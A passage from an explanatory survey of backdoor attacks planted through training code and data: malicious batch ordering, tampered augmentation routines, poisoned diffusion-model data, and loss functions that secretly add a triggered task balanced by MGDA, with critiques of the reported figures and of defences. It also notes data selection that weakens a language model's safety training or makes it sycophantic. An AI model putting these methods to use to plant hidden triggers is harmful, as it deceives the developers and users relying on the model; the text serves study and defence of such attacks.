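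The triggers were also large, each affecting 30% of the image, whereas a single pixel was enough for BadNets on handwritten digits. Shumailov and colleagues say that their method controls the network's answer mainly when the input is unlike the training data and the network would probably make a mistake anyway. A large trigger helps to create such an input.

Data-ordering attacks had some success with other goals. With batches of 32, a backdoor in a small text classifier, triggered by 50 commas, worked 68.76% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 57.96% when the attacker used a surrogate. With batches of 128, the rate was 5% or less. Ordering attacks also made four image networks misclassify one particular image. Three of the networks needed about ten malicious batches or fewer, VGG-16 needed about 50, and none lost more than 10% of its accuracy.

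It is hard to match a gradient closely with genuine examples. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) studied model owners who want to hide what they trained on by claiming that a different batch produced the same update. When existing methods found a substitute batch, the error in its update was often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal rounding differences between computers, so an auditor who repeated the training step would notice.

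A backdoor can work with a rougher match because the network learns it over several batches. The auditor's test wouldn't expose the backdoor either, since the network trained on the recorded batches and repeating the step would give the recorded result. The auditor would have to check that the batches were chosen at random.

### Later evidence

The original experiments used small datasets and an unusually high learning rate. The CIFAR-10 models used Adam, a common optimiser, at a rate of 0.1, compared with its default of 0.001. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacks need a sufficiently high learning rate.

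Research on fairness provides independent evidence at an ordinary learning rate. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks at a rate of 0.001 to predict from census data whether people earn at least $50,000. After each epoch, they measured the gap in error rates between men and women. The gap rose and fell almost in step across runs that shared a data order but started from different parameters (correlation 0.94), but not across runs that shared starting parameters and used different orders (correlation 0.04).

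They then gave fully trained networks one more epoch of the same data, ordered so that the last batches contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one. The gap between the sexes widened considerably despite two standard methods for reducing bias, while overall performance changed little. An attacker could therefore make a model less fair without a loss of accuracy that would reveal the attack.

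Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness depends mostly on the latest updates, so an attacker would need to control the end of training. Another epoch in random order would probably undo much of the harm. By contrast, Shumailov and colleagues reported damage that lasted 90 epochs, but they measured general accuracy and used a different network and a much higher learning rate.

A recent attempt to reduce general accuracy by ordering alone had a much smaller effect. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets ReLU units, which receive no gradient and stop learning if they output zero for every example. The attack chooses the first training examples to push one layer's weights down as far as possible. In a single run, with an attacker who could see the whole model, placing 100 selected MNIST images ahead of the other 59,900 lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to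 95.04%. A separate attack that added 200 synthetic images usually lowered accuracy to between 86% and 88%, even when the victim shuffled the data.

Theory gives some reason to worry about larger models. Kim, Cha and Yun (2025), in *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow*, studied a program that repeats one fixed order for $K$ epochs over $n$ examples. They focused on cases where $K$ is smaller than the condition number, which measures how much steeper the loss is in some directions than in others. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the remaining error is

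$$\frac{1}{\mu nK}\ \text{ with random sampling,}\qquad\text{and can be as large as}\quad \frac{G^2}{\mu K}\ \text{ with a bad fixed order.}$$

Here $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of the loss, and $G$ limits how far the gradient of one example can differ from the average. More data reduces the error under random sampling but not under the worst fixed order. The harm from a bad order shrinks over many epochs, but Kim and colleagues point out that large language models typically train for few. Their proofs assume a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. They also prove that some orders are better than random ones.

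Nobody appears to have published a test of a malicious data order on a large language model. The nearest experiments involved selecting data instead of ordering it. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) describes a way to pick harmless examples that weaken a model's safety training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the selected examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 20% to over 70%. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers made a language model more sycophantic by training it on 25,000 preference pairs chosen from 740,000 existing ones. These results show that an attacker can do harm by choosing which unaltered data a model is trained on, but not that rearranging a full dataset could have the same effect.

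Researchers have tested few defences against ordering attacks. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) repeats parts of a training run with several cloud providers and compares the results. The researchers acknowledge that reordering alone can plant a backdoor, but they tested only attacks that used altered data. Their method also has to tolerate some differences in data order between honest providers, which could make a malicious order harder to notice.

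The threat is also limited because anyone who controls the data loader can usually alter images in memory, which plants a far more reliable backdoor. Choosing among genuine examples makes sense mainly for an attacker who expects someone to inspect the data as it reaches the model.

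## How can a data augmentation routine plant a backdoor?

Augmentation code already alters training images in memory, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to break into the data loader or search for genuine images with useful gradients.

### Why this code is exposed

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) examine what an attacker could do from inside each step of building a model. A step that checks the dataset only needs to read it, so tampering with its copy of the data doesn't affect later steps. Augmentation is meant to modify data, and the next step uses the modified version. Augmentation during training leaves the stored dataset unchanged.

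Keeping a record of the augmented images would take a lot of storage, because the routine makes new random changes in every epoch. Rance and colleagues trained some of their networks on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, so a full record of one such run would contain 15 million images. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that training only needs read access to the dataset, so developers can make it read-only to prevent tampering. This protects the files, but a malicious augmentation routine doesn't need to change them. Developers who augment their data once, while assembling the dataset, and save the result do have a stored copy to inspect.

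The attacker also has to get the code into someone's training program. Rance and colleagues first imagined an attacker who publishes malicious versions of common augmentation methods. In the 2023 workshop version of their paper, they narrowed this to methods that the common libraries don't include yet. The narrower threat is more plausible because a popular library has many users who might notice a strange change, whereas someone who wants to try a new method may find only one implementation of it.

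### An ordinary transform as the trigger

The first of their three attacks is BadNets with the trigger replaced by a standard image transform $T$, such as a 45-degree rotation. For each training example, the routine returns

$$(x,y)\ \to\ \begin{cases}(T(x),\,0) & \text{with probability } s,\\ (x,\,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network learns to put rotated images in class 0 and to classify upright ones normally. The routine chooses at random which images to poison, so the poisoned set changes from epoch to epoch. With $s=0.1$, a given image has the false label in about one epoch out of ten and its true label in the rest.

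The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.43 | 10.08 | 78.13 | 2.33 |
| Rotation by 45° | 94.66 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 94.37 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Inverted colours | 94.05 | 98.96 | 77.54 | 95.91 |
| Vertical flip | 92.46 | 98.73 | 74.97 | 91.94 |
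| CutMix with class 0 | 94.43 | 99.34 | 77.44 | 99.33 |
| CutMix with another class | 94.56 | 99.48 | 77.49 | 99.23 |

Most of these triggers lower clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network with the rotation backdoor scores 0.23 points higher than the untouched network on CIFAR-10, but that difference is probably chance, and Rance and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs. The vertical flip lowers accuracy the most, by 1.97 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.16 on CIFAR-100, because it is harder for the network to recognise. A handwritten 3 or 8, for example, looks much the same after a vertical flip, so the network gets two different labels for nearly the same picture.

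CutMix is a standard augmentation method that replaces part of one image with part of another and combines their labels. It changes labels even without a backdoor, so a developer could not identify the backdoor just by finding altered labels. The CutMix backdoor was weaker on MNIST, with a success rate of 81% to 84%.

This attack can only use the transform itself as the trigger, which limits where it is useful. Rance and colleagues point out in the workshop version that nobody can invert the colours of a real traffic sign. They suggest image filters as a better target. Someone who wants to upload a banned picture could invert its colours first, and a backdoored filter would let it through. Some of the other transforms can happen by accident. A tilted phone or an out-of-focus lens could set off the backdoor, and users might notice that blurry photographs of all kinds end up in one class. A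 developer who tests the model on blurred or rotated images would find the backdoor immediately.

The workshop version also tests three existing defences against the rotation backdoor, with a tenth of the images rotated. Two left the backdoor's success rate at 100%. One of these tries to isolate the poisoned part of the dataset, which doesn't exist here. The other repairs the model using a separate set of clean images. Its failure depends on the defender passing those images through the same augmentation routine, which contaminates them. The third defence, neural attention distillation, retrains the model with guidance from a copy fine-tuned on clean data. It reduced the success rate to 9.11%, about the same as for an untouched network.

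### A generator that draws the wrong digit

Anyone who compares a few augmented images with their labels would spot the false labels in most versions of the first attack. The second attack leaves the labels unchanged and alters what is in the picture. It uses a DAGAN, a neural network that generates a new image of the same class from a real image and some random numbers.

Rance and colleagues trained a DAGAN on MNIST to behave normally for every digit except 1. When its input is a 1, it sometimes generates another 1 and sometimes a 0 with the trigger pattern stamped on it. The label is still "1", so a classifier trained on the output learns to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1. Because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's parameters, reading the source code won't reveal it.

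Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because it changes no labels. It isn't clean-label in the usual sense, since a person can see that a 0 labelled "1" is wrong. Inspecting the images would expose it as easily as the first attack, but they expect few people to look because generated images normally go straight to the network.

The next table shows the results as percentages. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters, reduced for these experiments to 50 classes with 15 training images each.

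| Share of target-class images replaced | MNIST, clean | MNIST, success | Omniglot, clean | Omniglot, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 99.25 | 0.00 | 84.14 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 75.91 | 38.60 | 53.10 | 73.33 |
| 50% | 83.30 | 99.65 | 29.66 | 53.33 |
| 75% | 60.33 | 85.12 | 26.21 | 100.00 |

Even in the best MNIST result, the error rate on clean data rises from 0.75% to 16.70%. A developer who measured accuracy with and without the generator would stop using it. It isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the backdoor, because Rance and colleagues compare the backdoored generator with training without a generator, not with a DAGAN without a backdoor. They suspect the task is too hard. An ordinary DAGAN only has to vary the image it receives, but this one has to recognise the digit and sometimes draw a different one from scratch.

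The Omniglot success rates are also less precise than they look. They equal 11/15, 8/15 and 15/15, which suggests that they come from very few test images.

### Steering the random settings of AugMix

The third attack produces neither false labels nor wrong pictures. It exploits AugMix, a published augmentation method that applies several short chains of simple transforms to an image and blends the results with the original:

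$$A_{w,m}(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,T_i(x).$$

Each $T_i$ is one chain of transforms. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $m$ is the share of the original image in the blend. An honest routine draws all these numbers at random. The malicious one chooses them so that the batch has nearly the same gradient as a poisoned one:

$$\min_{w,\,m}\ \Big\|\nabla_\theta L(\hat{X};\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L\big(A_{w,m}(X);\hat\theta\big)\Big\|.$$

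Here $X$ is the genuine batch, $\hat{X}$ is a copy with the trigger and false labels, and $\hat\theta$ are the parameters of a surrogate model that the routine trains alongside the victim's network. The victim trains only on $A_{w,m}(X)$, with the correct labels.

The one-parameter network from the first section shows how a blend can redirect training. At $\theta=1$, the example $x=2$, $y=3$ has a gradient of $-4$, so training raises $\theta$. Suppose a transform doubles the input to 4. With $m=0.25$, the blended input is $0.25\cdot 2+0.75\cdot 4=3.5$, and the gradient is $2(3.5-3)\cdot 3.5=3.5$. Training now lowers $\theta$, even though the label is unchanged and $m$ is a value a benign routine might have drawn. By varying $m$ between 0 and 1, the attacker can get any gradient from $-4$ to 8.

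The data-ordering backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues has the same objective, but its attacker can only pick the best of 300 random batches. AugMix's settings vary continuously, so Rance and colleagues could optimize them by gradient descent, with 200 steps for each malicious batch. Trying random settings instead didn't improve the match much.

They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for ten normal epochs and then on ten malicious batches. The trigger was the flag-like pattern from the data-ordering experiments.

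| Batch size | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Clean accuracy, attack (%) | Success, no attack (%) | Success, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.07 | 79.73 | 13.61 | 84.73 |
| 64 | 83.96 | 79.53 | 12.94 | 89.88 |
| 128 | 83.83 | 79.10 | 10.62 | 95.77 |

Larger batches help because each image has its own settings to adjust. With 20 chains per image, each image has 21 adjustable numbers, so a batch of 32 has 672 and a batch of 128 has 2,688. Clean accuracy falls by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, much more than with the rotation backdoor.

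The networks were also far from fully trained. They reached about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-50 in the first experiment reached 94.43% after 300 epochs. The malicious batches came at the end of training, and Rance and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives further normal training. With batches of 128, the flag pattern alone made the untouched network misclassify 31.90% of images.

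Inspecting the augmented images would not expose the attack, because unmodified AugMix could have produced each of them. The code is harder to disguise, because an ordinary augmentation routine can process each image independently, while this one has to handle whole batches, train a second network and run an optimisation before returning anything. Rance and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a noticeable amount of time and that someone who read the source carefully could detect the attack.

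### Does AugMix beat data ordering?

Rance and colleagues write that their attack "outperforms Shumailov et al. (2021) significantly", by 5.2%. This is the relative difference between their 95.77% success rate and 91.03%, the highest rate in Shumailov and colleagues' data-ordering paper. The absolute gain is 4.74 percentage points. The next table compares the AugMix result with the best data-ordering results. The ranges are standard deviations across target classes.

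| | AugMix | Ordering, attacker sees the model | Ordering, attacker uses a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 95.77 | 91.03 ± 12.96 | 68.07 ± 18.55 |
| Change in clean accuracy (points) | −4.73 | −1.14 | −0.15 |
| Victim's network | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | VGG16 |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | none needed | ResNet-18 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 | 128 |

A gap of 4.74 points is small next to a standard deviation of 12.96, and Rance and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for their own figure. But their comparison understates the gap in one respect. The AugMix attacker can't see the victim's model, so the fairer comparison is with the last column, where the gap is almost 28 points.

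That larger gap is also hard to interpret, because the AugMix surrogate had the same design as the victim's network, while the data-ordering surrogate had a different one. Surrogates usually work better when the designs match, but an attacker who publishes augmentation code for strangers wouldn't know which network they will train. The victims' networks also differed between the two attacks, and the AugMix attack lowered clean accuracy more. The success rates therefore don't show which attack is stronger.

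Adjusting settings continuously does seem to match a gradient more closely than picking among random batches, and the evidence for this narrower claim is better. Rance and colleagues measured how closely each method imitated the malicious gradient, averaged over 95 batches, and AugMix had the smaller error after 200 steps. The workshop version repeats the 5.2% figure and reports the same accuracies and success rates.

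### Flareon: a different warp for every class

Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Flareon*, found a much simpler way to leave the labels alone. Their routine slightly warps some of the training images by shifting pixels a short distance, and it uses a different pattern of shifts for each class. All the warped dogs have the dog warp and all the warped cats have the cat warp. If $W_c$ is the warp for class $c$ and $S$ is the set of warped images in a batch, the loss becomes

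$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(W_{y_i}(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right].$$

The attack uses the ordinary loss function, and a warped image of a dog labelled "dog" looks correct. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's data, network design or training settings, and the change to the code is small.

In every warped training image, the animal's shape and the warp both indicate the correct class, so the network can learn to use either. Suppose it adds up points for each class, and the shape in some photograph of a cat contributes 5 points to "cat". If the attacker applies the dog warp and this contributes 8 points to "dog", the network classifies the image as "dog". Training doesn't discourage the network from giving the warp so much weight, because the shape and the warp always indicated the same class in the warped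 training images.

The same reasoning applies to every class, so the model has one backdoor for each class. Flareon lets the attacker choose the wrong answer for each input after training, by choosing which warp to apply, whereas BadNets requires the attacker to choose the trigger's wrong answer during training.

Flareon's warping is closely related to the noise with one pattern per class that Tao and colleagues used to spoil a whole dataset. But Flareon leaves some images unwarped, so the network still has to learn what the animals look like and stays accurate on clean images.

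Qin and colleagues report high success rates for any choice of target, and better accuracy on clean images than attacks that require more control over training. But the routine has to warp images of every class, so anyone who inspects its output has many examples to find.

Flareon needs each image's label to choose which warp to apply. Rotations and crops don't need the label, so a reviewer would have reason to suspect a warping function that takes it as an input. This isn't proof of an attack, however, because CutMix and similar methods use labels legitimately.

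### Generative models that supply training data

Developers who have too few photographs increasingly generate more with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. They download a public model, prompt it with the name of each class, and add the generated images to their real data. Whoever trained the public model then has some control over the training set of every classifier trained on its images.

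Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, tested what happens when that person is malicious. They trained a diffusion model on images in which every image of one target class contained a faint trigger. The model learned the trigger as part of the class's appearance and reproduced it in the images it generated. If the target class is aeroplanes, a victim who asks for ordinary pictures of aeroplanes gets convincing ones that contain the trigger. The label "aeroplane" is still correct, so the attack is fully clean-label, unlike the DAGAN backdoor. Lu and colleagues call theirs the first attack to work through a supply of generated data, although Rance and colleagues had planted a backdoor with a generator three years earlier.

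In the main experiments, the victim mixed equal numbers of real and generated images, so with ten classes, the generated images of the target class made up 5% of the training set. The table compares the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with the rate when the attacker puts the same triggers directly into 5% or 2.5% of real training images.

| Trigger | Direct, 5% (%) | Generator trained with all target images altered (%) | Direct, 2.5% (%) | Generator trained with half of them altered (%) |
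|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, a regular wave pattern | 96.80 | 99.61 | 91.43 | 76.30 |
| Label-consistent | 67.27 | 72.19 | 36.18 | 14.13 |
| Narcissus | 98.79 | 63.29 | 97.88 | 58.61 |
| COMBAT | 97.72 | 75.03 | 93.28 | 63.51 |

The generator preserves the simple wave pattern completely, but Narcissus and COMBAT, which rely on fine details, lose much of their strength. Altering only half of the target class weakens the attack more than it does with direct poisoning, because the generator then reproduces the trigger less consistently. This hardly limits a real attacker, who controls the generator's training data and can alter all of it.

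A victim who checked accuracy on clean images would be encouraged to keep using the augmentation. With the wave trigger, the classifier was 94.20% accurate, compared with 93.8% for one trained on real images alone. An honest generator would have given 94.53%, but the victim doesn't have one for comparison.

Training a large image generator from scratch takes hundreds of hours of processor time, so Lu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a popular public model, which took about an hour. Simply fine-tuning it on images with the COMBAT trigger produced a success rate of only 2.5% on a ten-class part of ImageNet. They say this is because the model retains strong tendencies from its original training, works on a compressed version of each image that loses fine detail, and tends to treat a faint trigger as noise during its denoising steps.

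Another difficulty was that the trigger leaked into pictures of the other classes. A pattern that appears in every class doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, so training doesn't push the classifier to rely on it. When Lu and colleagues left out the part of their method that prevents this, the success rate was 0.2%. The full method, with a smoother trigger that is the same in every image, raised it to 46.5%, and the wave pattern reached 63.7%. An attack that uses a tampered version of a popular model therefore needs few resources but is much less reliable than BadNets.

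People with very little real data depend most on generated images. In one test, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on five real photographs and 800 generated ones per class. The generated images raised accuracy on clean images by more than ten percentage points, and the backdoor still worked.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tries to avoid the compression problem by putting the trigger into Stable Diffusion's latent space, the compressed form in which the model builds an image, instead of into the pixels.

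### Graphs, program code and text

Several recent attacks use augmentation operations as triggers without changing anyone's augmentation code. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* describes an attack on networks that classify graphs, such as molecules or groups of connected users. Earlier attacks inserted a small extra subgraph, which can stand out as an anomaly. The newer attack changes or removes connections in the existing graph, as ordinary graph augmentation does. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) applies a related idea to image datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples.

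Program code is especially well suited to this kind of attack because there are many ways to rewrite a program without changing what it does, such as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) studies such rewrites as triggers for models that process code. Earlier attacks on these models inserted something extra into the program, which a reviewer could find.

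In all three cases the attacker poisons the dataset, so anyone can inspect the altered examples on disk. Almost all published attacks that work through the augmentation step itself are on images. Developers also augment text, for example by swapping in synonyms or having a language model paraphrase it. A malicious routine could tamper with sentences in memory in the same way, but how well that would work is an open question.

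## How can a changed loss function plant a backdoor?

Augmentation code has no access to the victim's network, so the AugMix attack had to train a surrogate. The blind attack of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needs no surrogate because the altered loss code works directly with the victim's network, even though the attacker never sees that network.

### A hidden second loss

For each batch it attacks, the altered code first computes the ordinary loss. It then copies the images, adds the trigger to each copy, gives the copies the attacker's labels, and runs them through the same network. Finally, it returns a weighted sum of the two losses:

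$$\ell_{\text{blind}}=\alpha_0\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\alpha_1\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^*),\,y^*\big).$$

Here $x^*$ is an image with the trigger and $y^*$ is the attacker's label for it. The weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are positive and add up to 1.

The rest of the training program stays the same. Frameworks such as PyTorch record the calculations that lead to the loss and work backwards through them to find the gradient. The gradient of $\ell_{\text{blind}}$ therefore includes the backdoor term, and the victim's own optimiser uses that gradient to update the parameters.

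The attacker doesn't need the data in advance because the trigger is a fixed operation, such as painting nine pixels in a corner, that works on any image. The false label is either always the same or computed from the true one by a rule. The attacker does need to know the general kind of data, since white pixels, for example, make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.

The network learns from mislabelled images, as in BadNets, but these images exist only briefly, inside the loss function. Someone who inspects the dataset, or even the augmented batches, finds only genuine images with correct labels.

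In BadNets, the number of poisoned examples determines how much the backdoor counts in the total loss. An attacker who changes the loss function has to set the weights instead. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the network doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy falls and the victim may notice. The right balance depends on the data and the network, which the attacker can't see. When a network trains from scratch, both losses start at a similar level because its predictions are close to random. When the victim fine-tunes a trained network, the ordinary loss is already low, but the backdoor loss is very high because the network almost never outputs the attacker's label. The same weights would therefore produce a very different balance in the two cases.

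The balance also shifts during training as the network learns one task faster than the other. An attacker who ran the training could try several loss weights and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't measure the result or change the code afterwards.

### The shortest average of two gradients

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solve this by having the altered code calculate the weights during training. The code uses the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for an update that improves every task at once. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) developed it for problems with several competing criteria. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to deep networks that learn several tasks.

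Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss and $g_2$ the gradient of the backdoor loss. MGDA chooses the weight $\alpha$ that makes their weighted average as short as possible:

$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \big\|\alpha\,g_1+(1-\alpha)\,g_2\big\|_2^2.$$

For two tasks, there is an exact formula:

$$\alpha=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|_2^2}.$$

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead.

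Suppose a network has two parameters, with $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0,2)$. Then $g_2-g_1=(-1,2)$, the top of the fraction is 4 and the bottom is 5, so the weights are 0.8 for the ordinary loss and 0.2 for the backdoor. The combined gradient is

$$v=0.8\,(1,0)+0.2\,(0,2)=(0.8,\,0.4).$$

A small step $-\eta v$ lowers a loss with gradient $g$ by about $\eta\,(g\cdot v)$. Both $g_1\cdot v$ and $g_2\cdot v$ are 0.8, so with $\eta=0.1$ both losses fall by about 0.08. Equal weights would give the combined gradient $(0.5,1)$, which lowers the ordinary loss by about 0.05 and the backdoor loss by about 0.2. MGDA therefore limits the influence of the task with the larger gradient.

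As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the weighted average moves in a straight line from $g_2$ to $g_1$, and MGDA picks the point $v$ on that line closest to zero. Unless $v$ is at one end, it is perpendicular to the line, so $g_1\cdot v=g_2\cdot v=\|v\|^2$. This is positive whenever $v$ isn't zero, so the two losses fall equally.

MGDA's advantage over fixed weights is clearer when the tasks conflict. For example, $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$ pull the first parameter in opposite directions. Equal weights give a combined gradient of $(-0.5,0.5)$, and a step with $\eta=0.1$ lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.15 but raises the ordinary loss by 0.05. MGDA chooses weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which give $(0.1,0.3)$, and the same step size lowers both losses, though only by about 0.01.

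If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as $(1,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ do, the shortest average is zero and the algorithm makes no update. Désidéri proved that either the shortest average is zero or a small step against it improves all the tasks. A point where the average is zero is called Pareto stationary.

The guarantee applies only to a small, plain gradient step and to the losses on the current batch, but several of the attacked networks used Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter. MGDA also stops at just one of many possible compromises between the tasks.

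In most backdoor attacks, however, the conflict is mild because, as with BadNets, a network that can recognise the trigger can learn both tasks.

### From hens to hidden face recognition

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on four kinds of model. Each cell in the last two columns of the next table gives the percentage without the attack, then with it.

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
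|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3 → 65.3 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 69.1 → 69.1 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1 → 68.9 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1 → 68.7 | 0 → 99 |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8 → 96.0 | 1 → 95 |
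| Counting faces | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3 → 86.9 | 4 → 62 |
| Judging film reviews | A name | Answer "positive" | 91.4 → 91.3 | 53 → 98 |

The ImageNet models were ResNet-18 networks. In training from scratch, the altered code waited until the loss fell below 2 before adding the backdoor, and the network still had time to learn it. The toy trigger was an Android figure, which the code represented by painting green and yellow rectangles onto training images. The researchers then tested the model on photographs they took in a zoo.

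The number reader shows that a hidden task can be a rule, like the "next digit" rule in BadNets, instead of a fixed answer. Given a picture of 73, the network normally outputs 73. With one trigger it adds the digits and outputs 10, and with the other it multiplies them and outputs 21. The altered code can compute the false label from the true label alone. An untouched model scores about 10% on the addition test because the digits of a number such as 07 add up to the number itself.

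In the face-counting experiment, a model that seems only to measure how busy a place is also recognises particular people. Its outputs normally run from "1" to "5 or more". Switching off one pixel makes the same five outputs show which of four chosen people, if any, is in the photograph. An attacker who could see only a public attendance display could then find out which of the four, if any, was there.

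The 62% success rate is well above the 20% expected from guessing evenly among five answers, but this attack is less blind than the others. To train the network to recognise someone, the altered code must identify which training photographs show that person. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read the names from the photographs' metadata or run its own face classifier. However, many collections have no such metadata, and a face classifier would be unusual in a loss function.

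The trigger for the film-review backdoor is the name of Ed Wood, a director known for very bad films. During fine-tuning, the altered code replaced a random part of each copied review with the name and labelled the result positive. The model then classified genuine reviews as positive if they mentioned him, including one whose writer called the film the worst they had ever seen. The attack's success rate is 98%, compared with 53% for an untouched model, which scores that high because about half of all reviews are positive. Few reviews in the test set mention Ed Wood, so the 98% was probably measured mostly on reviews with the name inserted.

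### Did the attack need automatic weights?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA against fixed weights on the number reader, which has three losses to balance. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Weights | Reading the number | Multiplying the digits | Adding the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76 | 0.99 | 9.59 |
| Fixed, one third each | 94.48 | 94.03 | 93.13 |
| MGDA | 96.04 | 95.47 | 95.17 |

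The paper describes the gain in ordinary accuracy over fixed weights as "at least 3%", but these figures show a gain of 1.56 percentage points. Fixed weights of a third each, the most obvious choice, also planted both backdoors. In a separate comparison on the same task, MGDA did better than training on batches with a fixed share of triggered images, whatever the share.

Later research on multi-task learning without backdoors gives more reason to doubt that MGDA is generally better. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares MGDA and similar methods with a plain sum of the losses. No method consistently beat the plain sum once the researchers added standard measures against overfitting. One of their tests used pictures of paired digits much like those in the number reader. They suggest that the more complex methods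 work partly by reducing overfitting, which might explain why the model with the backdoors read numbers slightly better than the clean one. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) lists other studies in which fixed weights did about as well.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found that equal weights did well when the tasks had the same kind of output, the same loss function and similar learning speeds. When the tasks interfered more with one another, many of the newer methods did clearly better, although MGDA wasn't among the eight that the researchers judged promising. A backdoor shares its output layer and loss function with the ordinary task, but a network usually learns it much faster, so it only partly meets the conditions under which equal weights did well.

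Gama and Grassi also found that well-chosen fixed weights could compete with the specialised methods, but they know of no way to predict the right weights without trying them. An ordinary developer can run the training again with different weights, but a blind attacker has only one attempt. The case for using MGDA in this attack therefore depends on the attacker's lack of access, not on MGDA being generally better than fixed weights.

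### Can the victim notice the extra computation?

An ordinary training step has one forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The attack adds a forward pass for the triggered copies and two backward passes for the separate gradients that MGDA needs, making five passes in total. It also needs more memory, because each forward pass stores its intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

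The *Flareon* paper criticises the blind attack for doubling the number of passes in a training step. It argues that this slows training and that experienced developers could easily spot the change with a profiler, a tool that shows what a program spends its time on. *Flareon*, the attack that gives each class its own warp, avoids these problems because it adds only a few operations per pixel.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov anticipated this objection and reply that time and memory use vary greatly with the hardware, batch size and other settings, so a developer would have to know in advance how much the training should use. Many popular frameworks have no such reference figures. The attack also doesn't have to run at every step. In one test on the film-review model, the code altered only 10% of the batches, which greatly reduced the extra time and memory. Clean accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%,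 compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack.

This reply is convincing for someone training an unfamiliar model for the first time, but weaker for a team that retrains the same model every week, because they would notice a sudden slowdown after a software update. It also doesn't fully answer the point about profiling, because a profiler can count passes as well as measure time, and an extra forward pass shows up on any hardware. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov rely on the same fact in their proposed defence, which compares the recorded calculations behind the loss with a trusted copy.

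An extra pass doesn't prove an attack, because some legitimate methods, such as adversarial training, need many extra passes. The developer therefore has to know which calculations to expect.

### When the attacker runs the training

Two years before the blind attack, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) described an attacker with more control. Federated learning lets many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to randomly chosen devices. They train it on their own data and return the changes, which the server averages and uses to update the shared model. Phones can use this method to train a model that predicts the next word without revealing what their owners type. Someone who takes over a phone controls all of its local training, including the loss function, but not the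 server or the other phones.

In the word-prediction experiments, the attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. The ordinary loss measures the error at every word of a 64-word sequence. The attacker put the sentence at the end of each sequence and measured the error only at the last word. Training on this loss taught the model to predict the chosen word and changed little else.

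The attacker could also combine two aims in one loss:

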